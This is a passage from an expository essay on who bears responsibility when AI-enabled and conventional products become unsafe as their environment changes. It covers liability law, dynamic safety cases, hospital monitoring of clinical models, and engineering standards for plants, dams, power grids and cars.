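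These forecasts come from organisations whose members would bear the costs. BusinessEurope criticises the Commission for legislating without hard evidence, yet offers no figures for its own prediction about prices. Economists have better evidence, and it partly supports the industry. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied a sudden rise in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although patents in the suppliers' own field did not drop significantly. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) matched lawsuits with product launches at leading device firms. It found that both the defendants and other firms in the same device category became less likely to introduce new products. But it found no such decline in other categories, and the firms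 did not patent less.

Small aircraft are a closer parallel to drift because they stay in use for decades. In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for such aircraft once they reached 18 years of age. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008) reports that an industry that had been "all but defunct" was by then employing large numbers of people again, and also describes the frustration of crash victims and their lawyers. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the 18-year cut-off to test whether aircraft became more dangerous when liability ended. Its theory was that owners who cannot sue the maker have more reason to take care. The end of liability was associated with a reduction of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

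That result is the best empirical support for the release-date view, but it comes from a case favourable to that view. The makers had long since lost control of the aircraft, and the owners decided how to maintain and fly them. A patient with an implant or a passenger in a robotaxi has no similar way to make up for the maker's absence. The implant studies cannot show whether the missing products would have been worth having, and they concern liability in general rather than a duty to watch for change.

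### Honest limits and old products

A declared ODD makes the limits of testing public. If the maker of a delivery robot excludes snow, the buyer can keep the robot indoors in winter and the regulator knows what the tests covered. If the maker were still held responsible for accidents in snow, it would have less reason to define the ODD precisely. The FDA's reminder to laboratories about COVID-19 tests also relied on stated limits.

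Such a limit only protects people if someone can read it and act on it. CLEPA argues that the public can expect little of the map data in a navigation system, because the driver still has to watch the road, but accepts that expectations are much higher when a highly automated vehicle uses location data to steer. Koopman and Widen's demand that the vehicle enforce its own ODD is strongest for these vehicles. A defender of the release-date view can accept that demand, because the maker knew at release that no driver would be watching. Makers can also abuse ODD limits, for example by excluding rain for a car sold in Manchester, where it rains often.

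BusinessEurope endorses the rule, already in the 1985 directive, that a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. Most methods of out-of-distribution detection for neural networks date from after 2016, so it would be unfair to call a camera system from 2012 badly designed for lacking one. Makers would also have a reason to delay improvements if each one counted against their earlier models. The rule only concerns blame, so a regulator may still require a recall of the 2012 system if it is dangerous.

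### When the specification was wrong from the start

Some designs are already inadequate on the day of release, as Waymo's robotaxis were for freeway roadworks. Another example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 with software that its engineers had reused from a rocket with a different flight path.

Careful defenders of the release-date view do not dispute such cases. They judge a design by the knowledge available at release, not by whether it met the maker's written requirements. In functional safety, a missing requirement counts as a systematic fault. The exemption that MedTech Europe defends likewise applies only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to foresee, so a maker who failed to think of roadworks could not use it.

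The reply works less well for changes that a designer could foresee only in general terms. Insurance Europe objects that the EU proposal would require producers to anticipate "all possible misuses" of a product. By its own summary, though, the proposal refers to reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, so the dispute is about what is reasonable. Fixing the date of judgement does not resolve that dispute, because designers knew at release that hospitals change their equipment and that traffic grows. Someone who judges a design strictly by what was known at release can therefore still conclude that it needed a monitor.

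### The maker who can still change the product

The release date matters most for a company that has no control over a pump after selling it, and much less for one that can replace a car's software overnight. Under the directive (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The reason given in the German government's bill, in the Bundestag's records, is that such manufacturers can still prevent defects after the product has left the factory. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, concludes that the directive loosens the old rule of judging defects strictly from the moment of sale.

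Industry's replies mostly concern how far the new responsibility should extend. CCIA Europe's *Recommendations for Trilogues on the Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2023), from a technology trade association, proposes that the responsibility end with the software's anticipated lifecycle and depend on users installing updates. The German carmakers' association VDA also wants to exclude liability when the injured person failed to install an update the maker had supplied. VDMA, which represents machinery makers, considers the exemption for unforeseeable defects indispensable, but accepts that its new form follows from judging products over the period in which the manufacturer controls them. These limits are sensible, and in proposing them the associations concede that the release date is no longer decisive for connected products.

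A better reply is that a maker who can send an update may not know that one is needed. The maker of the mammography AI could perhaps have supplied a new threshold, but only if somebody had told it about the X-ray software upgrade. Updates also need testing. In the rainy-trips example, a revised system would need another 3,000 clean trips before anyone could make the same claim for it, and a hasty fix might be worse than the original problem. A maker therefore deserves some time to respond after learning of a change.

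Even so, this justifies only a delay, not a permanent exemption. The most plausible version of the position is that we should judge makers by what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they last had a practical chance to act. A firm that built a bridge in 1965 probably had its last chance on the day it handed the bridge over, while Waymo's last chance is seldom more than a few weeks in the past.

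## The case that later change is a duty of upkeep

A product can be well designed at release and still become unsafe because its surroundings change. On the upkeep view, whoever should have noticed and corrected the mismatch is at fault, and if nobody neglected that job, nobody is at fault. Few people would call a car badly designed because its tyres wear out, if the maker stated a minimum tread depth and the owner can measure it. Drift is harder to handle than tyre wear because the product itself may be unchanged. Upkeep then means maintaining the fit between the product and its environment, and it is less obvious whose job that is.

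Some people would assign the duty of upkeep to the maker, who should monitor the products in use, update them, warn users and recall the product if necessary. American courts often recognise part of this as a duty to warn after sale. Others would assign upkeep to the operator, who should check the product locally, keep it within its operational design domain and report trouble. In the case of the Michigan sepsis alerts, someone who holds the maker responsible would want to know whether Epic tracked alert rates across its customers' hospitals. Someone who holds the operator responsible would find little to criticise, because the hospital's nurses noticed the problem and its managers paused the alerts.

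### Safety cases tied to live data

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed a technical method for this upkeep. Engineers traditionally finish a safety case before release. In a dynamic safety case, they link parts of the argument to field data and decide in advance which results will require someone to revise it.

Treating later change as upkeep affects how one assigns fault. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk to certification specialists, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) pointed out that under the traditional approach, having to update the assurance argument after the system enters service implies that the argument was invalid from the start. If revision is instead a planned part of running the system, needing to revise the argument is not by itself evidence of a bad design.

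Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, show how to choose what to monitor. They go through a finished safety case claim by claim and ask what could foreseeably happen in service to defeat each one. For every such event they define a monitor, a criterion and a trigger. Their example is the part of a driverless car that detects objects, and some of its monitors are as follows:

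| What could undermine the safety case | What someone monitors | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than in testing | Missed pedestrians across the fleet per 1,000 miles | A rate more than 10% above the test rate |
| Road conditions differ from those in testing | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| The car differs from the test vehicle | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of a modification |
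| The camera is out of adjustment | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| The software differs from the tested version | Version number | A version that nobody has approved |

The 10% margin gives an early warning. In the example, the detector exceeded its safety requirement in tests by enough that it could miss 10% more pedestrians and still meet it.

After a trigger, engineers work out which claims it affects and whether the problem extends to the whole fleet or only to one region. They may find that they set the threshold badly. If the car is still safe, perhaps because another sensor detects the pedestrians that the camera misses, they record why. If it isn't safe, they have to act, for example by lowering the car's speed, keeping it out of certain conditions or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They also amend the safety case to state any restriction for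 as long as it lasts.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a responsible organisation to collate all this information, but they leave open which one, because that depends on the system and the regulatory regime. Fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners would all have to contribute. The manufacturer probably knows which software version is running, but a garage may be the only party that knows when someone last calibrated the camera. So even if the duty falls on the manufacturer, fulfilling it depends on other people's records.

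Later work has also tried to measure the change in risk. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, observe that the earlier approach could suggest which claims had failed but left the size of the added risk implicit. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway from camera images. They assume a target of at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations.

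Counting departures would be a slow way to check that target. If the true rate rose to four per million, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in the next 100,000 operations (e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67). Denney and Pai also set limits for individual safeguards, such as how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should, and then use the counts to recalculate the overall risk.

The paper is especially concerned with "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. On dry, clear days, for instance, an operator might let an aircraft stray further from the centreline so that it can leave the runway sooner. When nothing goes wrong, staff conclude that the change was safe and may relax something else. A maker who receives only accident reports would learn of this too late.

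None of these papers shows that dynamic safety cases reduce accidents. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave evaluation in operation to future work. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications "remain scarce". *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) lists maintaining a measure of confidence in the safety case during operation as a significant challenge. A simpler part of the idea has reached an industry standard, UL 4600, which requires makers to track their safety performance indicators and act on them, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains.

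### Local checks by hospitals

The argument for the operator's duty is well developed in medicine. A clinical model's accuracy depends on the patients, who differ from hospital to hospital. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that hospitals should therefore evaluate a model where they intend to use it, because a test on another population can make it look successful when it isn't. It cites an outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model that found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

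A hospital can check at installation whether a model suits its patients, but it would have to keep checking to find out whether those patients have since changed. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends that health systems assess whether they have the staff and skills for both tasks, including reviewing drift and recalibrating models.

Many hospitals say they do at least some of this. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national US survey with a response rate of 51%. Among the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, but only 58% had done so for all or most of them. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, yet 18% did not know whether any models had been evaluated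 or monitored. That leaves about 3% that reported no monitoring.

These figures probably overstate how common monitoring is. Hospitals reported on themselves, and the question covered "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check soon after launch would count. A related practice shows signs of improvement, as the share of hospitals that had tested all or most models for accuracy on their own data rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

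Smaller and more isolated hospitals monitor their models less. Among members of multi-hospital systems, 62% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figure was 47% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and 61% for other hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported a similar pattern in the 2023 survey, where hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models locally for accuracy and bias. According to *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, rural facilities often lack the necessary infrastructure, dedicated staff and funding.

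Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to maintain its model. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* makes this point about updating models with local data, and it applies to monitoring too. Suppose a hospital treats 20 sepsis patients a year and its model normally flags 80% of them, or 16. If the model deteriorates and flags only 60%, it will flag 12 on average. If the hospital investigates whenever the model flags 12 or fewer, a sound model would trigger an investigation by chance in about 3% of years, but the deteriorated model would escape notice in about 42%. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, they would have 200 patients, and the deteriorated model would flag about 120 of them instead of 160, a drop that chance could hardly explain.

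It is unreasonable to expect every hospital to detect drift alone. A hospital system can pool its hospitals' records, and a maker can pool its customers' records if they share them. The case for an operator's duty is stronger if that duty is to keep usable records, test for large errors and pass on what staff notice.

But formal expectations of hospitals are growing. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, and its standards include monitoring safety performance (HIT Consultant, 2026). The certification is voluntary, so the hospitals with the least capacity can ignore it.

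### Monitoring has to be designed in

The main weakness of the upkeep view is that monitoring often depends on features the designers must provide, such as logs, sensors and a way to deliver updates. If they leave these out, every unit lacks them from the day of release, which looks much more like a design fault than a failure of upkeep. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy warn that unless sufficient monitoring is in place before deployment, a claim in the safety case may fail without the operator knowing.

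For the automated valet parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, designers have to prepare by making each environmental condition measurable and setting boundaries for it. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the densest category of fog is visibility below 60 metres. If the car had no source of data on fog, even diligent maintenance would not enable the system to detect that fog had become a problem.

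But some monitoring can start later and outside the product. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count procedures such as maintenance records and incident reports as monitors, and an inspector can examine a 1965 bridge that has no sensors. Designers mainly need to preserve information that would otherwise be lost. A hospital can look up a patient's final diagnosis a year later, but it may be unable to reconstruct a model's score for that patient if the software never stored it. Wong and colleagues could compare sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals only because records of those alerts existed.

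A missing log of this kind is a reasonable basis for criticising the design, at least where the product's errors could kill someone. If the log exists and nobody reads it, the design is fine and the failure is one of upkeep. The same distinction applies to corrections. A maker that can send updates but neglects to do so has failed at upkeep, whereas a maker that sold a device with no practical means of correction made that choice at the design stage. (Regulation can also slow a correction, which is partly why the FDA lets makers seek approval for planned changes in advance.)

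### What makers and operators can see

Even a product with good logs may give its operator too little information. A hospital cannot tell that a model is missing 10% more cases than it did in testing unless the maker discloses the test results for comparable patients. The owner of one car also cannot measure how often the whole fleet misses pedestrians.

Operators may know little about the systems they have installed. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same national survey as Chang and colleagues and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Some of this steep rise may be due to how people answered the survey, but a hospital that does not know who made a model cannot easily report problems to the maker.

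Most hospitals also depend on outside suppliers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, in the 2025 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 68% used models from other companies, and many used both. Responsibility inside the hospital can also be divided. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals named several groups or people as accountable for evaluating models, which could mean thorough oversight or that everyone leaves it to someone else.

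Makers, by contrast, may not see what causes drift, because much of it happens on the operator's premises. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that when the FDA asked for comments on monitoring, the causes it listed included changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure. Hospital staff would usually learn of these first. Neither party can manage drift alone, so the maker should at least supply test results and say which changes matter, and the operator should report those changes when they happen.

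### When a third party changes the environment

Sometimes a third party, rather than the maker or operator, decides on the change. A road authority may introduce a new type of barrier, or a telephone company may switch on transmitters near an airport, as in the dispute over 5G and aircraft altimeters. The third party should arguably answer for the consequences, since it chose the change and knew when it would happen, but it may not know who relied on the old conditions.

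When the mammography equipment was upgraded, for example, the AI's maker may not have heard about it, and the equipment's supplier may not have known that a clinic fed the images to a particular AI. The clinic was best placed to know that it used the two together, so it had the best opportunity to rerun some old cases or ask the AI's maker for advice.

Whether the clinic *should* have done so depends largely on what the maker had told it. If the instructions said to retest after any change to the X-ray equipment, skipping the test would be a failure of upkeep. If the maker knew that its threshold depended on the equipment's software and gave no such instruction, most of the blame falls on the maker. If the maker could not reasonably have known this, it is hard to blame the clinic for not knowing it either.

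When a public place changes, there may be no equivalent of the clinic. A road authority cannot notify the maker of every automated car about every new barrier, and a passenger has no way to test the car's response. The duty to find out then falls mainly on the fleet operator. Waymo is both maker and operator, so it cannot pass the duty to a customer.

Anyone who holds the upkeep view must also accept that people sometimes get hurt even when everyone does the job properly. An equipment supplier might announce an upgrade, and a clinic might retest its AI as instructed, using test cases that happen to miss a problem caused by the upgrade. Patients would then undergo needless further tests although nobody had neglected a duty.

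## Standards for industrial plant, power, dams and bridges

In heavy industry, much of the debate about who should notice a change takes place in standards committees, long before any accident. The committees specify which assumptions engineers must record, who must check them and how often. Most of their rules treat later change as a maintenance issue, but the rules differ considerably in whether they require someone to look for changes or only to respond once a change has been noticed.

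### IEC 61508 and the record of demands

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. It covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Many industries have derived their own standards from it, including ISO 26262 for cars.

The standard divides a system's life into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning, and most of its requirements about the environment come early. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the first edition, requires engineers to begin by becoming thoroughly familiar with the equipment and its physical surroundings. They must consider hazards from neighbouring equipment, including equipment not yet installed. They then specify which external events the risk analysis will cover, and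 identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. The analysis must list its assumptions, including how often the engineers expect the safety system to have to act (the demand rate). This record must be maintained until the plant closes.

This resembles Leveson's list of assumptions, and the standard also provides a way to check one of them, the predicted demand rate. During operation, staff log the time and cause of every demand and how the safety system performed. In an example flowchart in the 1997 text, they compare the actual demand rate with the predicted one. If the actual rate is higher, they revise the risk analysis and may request a modification.

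Suppose a reactor's trip fails on one demand in 1,000 and its designers expected one demand every ten years. An accident should then happen about once in 10,000 years. If the river that cools the plant warms and dangerous pressure rises become four times as common, the trip still meets its specification, but the expected interval between accidents falls to 2,500 years. Operators would log about four demands per decade instead of one. If the original estimate were still right, only about 2% of decades would have four or more demands, so an attentive operator would have good reason to investigate well before an accident.

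This only works for changes that produce more demands. If summers become too hot for the trip's electronics, the number of demands may stay the same while the trip becomes less reliable. The first sign could be a failed test or, worse, a failed shutdown.

Nobody may start a modification without an authorised request, and engineers must first analyse its effect on safety. If it affects functional safety, they must return to an appropriate earlier phase and repeat every phase after it. A rise in a river's temperature is not itself a modification, and none of the 1997 text's examples of reasons for requesting one is a change in the physical environment. They include poor performance, repeated faults, new legislation and changes to the equipment or its use. A new hazard analysis is compulsory when later decisions alter the basis of earlier ones, but the warming of a river is not a decision. Periodic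 audits are also compulsory, and a good auditor might well ask about the river, but the clauses on operation and modification set no interval for re-examining the surroundings.

IEC 61508 therefore reflects the upkeep view and assigns most of the work to the operator. The designers supply the list of assumptions that the operator needs to check the log against. The standard leaves a gap for slow changes that don't trigger the safety system and that nobody decided to make.

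The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2023) addresses a related problem. It notes that most process plants predate the standard and that many have not had their safety equipment updated for years. It recommends periodic review because better technology changes what is reasonably practicable. This partly departs from the release-date view, since a plant that was good enough when it opened may not be good enough now, even if its surroundings have not changed.

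A third edition is being prepared to replace the 2010 one. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project entry for the new edition (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The main changes that IEC lists concern artificial intelligence, human factors, security, competence and the independence of assessors, but not gradual change in the environment.

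### What the AI documents add

Machine-learned parts fit badly into this scheme because their developers often have no full specification to return to. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to address this problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it word for word as an Indian standard.

TR 5469 deals with drift directly. Its examples of data drift, meaning a change in the inputs, include changes of season, a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, and inputs from operators that nobody foresaw. For concept drift it describes a sensor that measures how far a worker is from a machine, and a model that judges whether the distance is safe. If someone speeds up the machine without telling the model, the same distance is no longer safe. (The report defines concept drift as involving a change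 in the inputs as well, which its own example contradicts. The example fits the usual definition better.)

It also attributes some data drift to poor engineering, such as training data that never matched the place where the system would work. "Drift" in this sense includes conditions that existed from the start, like Waymo's freeway roadworks, and in such cases the design is clearly at fault. A maker who blames an accident on drift may therefore be unintentionally admitting a mistake.

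Developers following TR 5469 look for sources of drift during the risk analysis and plan measures against them. The system should ideally detect drift, distinguish it from ordinary noise and adapt. During operation, someone collects performance data and considers intervening if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. Where retraining is impractical, developers can build in a correction that the model estimates from its inputs, or let a person supervise the correction.

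Under IEC 61508, retraining a model that performs a safety function counts as a modification, so engineers must repeat the later phases. A model that keeps learning moves steadily away from the behaviour that its testers examined. TR 5469 therefore recommends that developers plan their update procedures from the earliest stages of design.

TR 5469 is the heavy-industry document closest to Koopman and Widen's position. But as a technical report it provides information, not requirements, and the word "ideally" gives manufacturers a lot of discretion.

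Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Engineers would use it alongside the existing standards. The third part, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

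The draft third edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) combines the two lines of work. It covers class II software only in combination with TS 22440. Class II means AI that existing methods cannot fully assess but additional methods can. If the final text keeps this clause, a maker of such a system could not claim conformity by following the older rules alone, and whatever TS 22440 requires about drift would become part of the ordinary standard.

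### Return periods and stationarity

A dam or sea wall can't be updated like software, so its designers have to forecast the conditions it will face. They usually design for an event of a certain rarity, such as the "100-year flood", the level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. Despite the name, a flood of this size can happen twice in a decade.

If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is:

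chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a structure that stands for 50 years, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. American bridge designers commonly assume a life of 75 years, over which the chance rises to about 53% even in an unchanging climate.

The calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that the river keeps varying within the same limits, so past records are a fair sample of future years. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), a short article in *Science*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that water managers should stop using this as their default assumption. Engineers had found ways to allow for the long-standing effects of dams, drainage and changes in land use, but climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow so much that, in their view, the assumption was no longer tenable.

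Suppose that the yearly probability rises steadily from 1% to 2% over the structure's 50 years. The designer now has to multiply 50 different chances of escaping a flood:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅₀)

The figure is about 53%, the same as for the 75-year bridge. In its final year the structure faces what has become a 50-year flood, although it is as strong as the drawings required.

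A designer who expected this could compensate by building for today's 150-year flood, assuming that floods of that size also double in frequency. The yearly probability would then rise from 0.67% to 1.33%, averaging 1%, which would bring the lifetime risk back to about 39.5%. This approach requires a forecast, but no monitoring or later decisions.

An owner cannot detect the trend by counting floods above the design level, because the expected number over 50 years is 0.5 if nothing changes and only 0.75 if the probability doubles during that time. Engineers have to use smaller floods, rainfall data or climate models instead.

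Keeping the old method is defensible where the trend is unclear. A 50-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no 100-year flood, so even the starting figure is uncertain, and a trend fitted to the same record can add more error than it removes. Serinaldi and Kilsby made a similar argument in *Stationarity is undead* (2015). This is a good reason to be cautious about precise forecasts, but it gives little reason to assume no change, which is also a forecast. An engineer can respond to the uncertainty by adding a margin.

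Design codes have adapted slowly. ASCE 7, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, sets minimum loads for buildings and other structures, and its wind and snow loads still come largely from past records. Its flood provisions have changed more. A 2023 supplement to the 2022 edition raised the design event for ordinary buildings from the 100-year to the 500-year flood, which lowers the chance of a flood exceeding the design level within 50 years from 39.5% to about 9.5% if the climate does not change. For coastal sites, the supplement also requires designers to allow for changes in sea level over at least 50 years. The minimum allowance is the rate recorded by gauges at the site, so a designer can comply without assuming that the rise will accelerate. The committee preparing the next edition, planned for 2028, has been working on how to include future conditions more generally.

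A code based on past records follows the release-date view, because an engineer who used the map in force at the time has complied. The sea-level rule goes further by requiring the design to tolerate a foreseeable change. For a sea wall, the demanding view makes sense only in this form, because the wall can be built higher in advance but has no way to signal that the sea has risen.

### Looking again on a schedule

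Nuclear power has the clearest rule for revisiting old assumptions. SSG-25, a 2013 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommends a periodic safety review of every nuclear power plant, normally every ten years. The guide bases this interval on the changes likely in that time, including changes in scientific knowledge, safety standards and the plant's natural, industrial and human surroundings.

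The review covers 14 "safety factors", such as ageing, equipment and staffing. For hazard analysis, another of these factors, reviewers use current data and methods to reassess the floods, earthquakes, extreme weather and nearby industry that the designers allowed for. They must also consider whether the protection will still be adequate at the end of the period the review covers. The operator then ranks the shortcomings and makes the improvements that are reasonable and practicable, and the regulator decides whether the result is good enough for the plant to continue operating.

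A review every ten years fills the gap in IEC 61508, because it takes place whether or not anyone has noticed a change. If a flood's yearly probability rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 50 years, it will have reached only 1.2% by the first review. But ten years is far too long to wait after a sudden change, such as a new gas terminal next door, so operators still need to reassess the plant when they learn of one.

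The IAEA's guides are recommendations, but in 2014 the European Union made a safety review of nuclear plants legally required at least every ten years. The United States has no such review and relies on continuous oversight by its regulator. A review schedule also does not guarantee action. Before the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner had newer tsunami estimates than the ones used in the design.

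Periodic review is the strictest form of the upkeep view. It implies no criticism of the original designers, who may have done excellent work with the data they had. But an operator who misses a slow change has either skipped the review or done it badly, which largely removes the excuse that finding the change was nobody's job.

The equivalent requirements for dams and bridges are weaker. Many large American hydroelectric dams undergo an independent inspection every five years. Under federal rules from 2021, every second inspection is a comprehensive assessment that re-examines the design assumptions, including those about floods. American highway bridges are usually inspected every two years. Their owners must also recalculate how much weight a bridge can carry when its condition or loads change enough to matter, and post weight limits if necessary. The owner of the 1965 bridge whose lorries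 have got heavier would therefore have to act, though posting a weight limit might be enough. The calculation covers only the traffic on a bridge, so it would not have caught the growth of the ships passing under the Baltimore bridge.

### Grid standards after the Texas freeze

In February 2021 severe cold shut down much of the power supply in Texas. The federal energy regulator, FERC, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, jointly counted 1,045 generating units with outages or other failures across Texas and the neighbouring region. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and over 200 died.

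The inquiry found that 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures warmer than the unit's own stated design limit. Most of these units should therefore have been able to run in that cold, so either the stated limit was wrong or somebody had neglected the insulation and heating. FERC and NERC had recommended winter protection after a similar freeze in 2011, but generators had been free to ignore the recommendation.

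NERC has since made cold-weather preparation compulsory. Its standard EOP-012 requires the owner of a generating unit to calculate an "extreme cold weather temperature" from local records. The temperature has been below this level in only 0.2% of the hours in December, January and February since 2000, or about four hours per winter. The owner must repeat the calculation at least every five years. If an existing unit cannot run at that temperature, the owner generally has to produce a plan to correct the problem. New units must meet a stricter design requirement.

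A second standard, TPL-008, which FERC approved in 2025, requires transmission planners to use a model to test whether the grid would survive extreme heat and extreme cold at least every five years. They choose the test events from at least 40 years of temperature data.

Both standards require upkeep on a schedule, much as the nuclear guide does, and base their numbers on past records. If the climate is warming, old records will tend to overstate the danger from cold, which is a safe error, but understate the danger from heat. Using the most extreme events of 40 years provides some margin, but the data would not include an unprecedented heatwave.

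### The Iberian blackout

The rules of a grid can also become outdated as the equipment connected to it changes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, cutting off more than 50 million people in less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the collapse as the first European blackout due to excessive voltage.

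Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs more of it pulls the voltage down. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their useful output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a solar farm delivering 100 megawatts might absorb about 20 megavars of reactive power. If it cut its output to 50 megawatts, it would absorb only about 10 megavars, even if the voltage was already too high.

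On the day of the collapse, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada, and another 1,655 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz and other provinces within 20 seconds. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage, which caused more generators to trip. Automatic defences disconnected customers, which is the usual remedy for a shortage of generation, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

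ENTSO-E found no single cause, and several of the factors it identified were rules:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, against 420 in Portugal. That left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect.
- Conventional power stations had to match their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes, and missing the target had no financial consequence.
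- Staff switched the grid's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. Only about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.

Operators also could not see in real time how far the generators' reactive power fell short of what the system needed, according to pv magazine. Some generators had protection settings that did not comply with the rules, an ordinary failure that has little to do with drift.

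The panel criticises the renewable plants for not responding to voltage, but it does not blame renewable energy as such. The plants did not respond mostly because of how Spain used them. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required them to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The operating procedure it cites dates from 2000, when conventional power stations dominated the grid. pv Europe reported that solar associations went further, saying that the law at the time did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control. Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

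It would be unfair to call a solar farm badly designed because it ran in the mode its grid operator expected. The problem seems instead to be that the rules were not kept up to date, which was a job for the grid operator and the regulator. The automatic defences are the best candidate for a design fault, since they could respond to a shortage of power but not to a rapid rise in voltage. The panel expressly declined to assign liability, but it recommended modernising those defences, and ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that regulation has to adapt as the power system evolves. ENTSO-E also described the remedies as technology that operators could already deploy, so it is hard to class the blackout as nobody's failure, even though Europe had never seen one like it.

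## Standards for road vehicles

Rules for road vehicles have multiplied over the past 15 years because each new document dealt with a kind of danger that the earlier ones left out. The oldest covers malfunctioning electronics. The newest, two UN regulations that governments adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to keep monitoring automated cars on the road. In between, the industry gradually gave up the idea that engineers can finish a safety analysis before the first sale.

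### ISO 26262 and the car with no fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, was first published in 2011, and a second edition followed in 2018. It deals with malfunctions and, according to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking enters thicker fog than its developers tested it in. The camera works as built but cannot make out a pedestrian, so the car does not brake. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because the system has no fault.

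The operating environment affects one step of ISO 26262. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how well drivers could control it, and how often the car is in a situation where it matters. The ratings together give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For example, a malfunction might be dangerous only on icy roads, but there it could kill someone and many drivers would fail to control it. It gets level B if cars spend less than 1% of their operating time on ice, level C between 1% and 10%, and level D above that.

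A maker that expected 0.5% would therefore develop the part to level B. If the cars end up in a colder market where the figure is 5%, the standard would have called for level C, even though every part still matches its specification. Makers who follow ISO 26262 also monitor their cars in the field, but they look for malfunctions, not for changes in how often roads freeze. A third edition has been in preparation but does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

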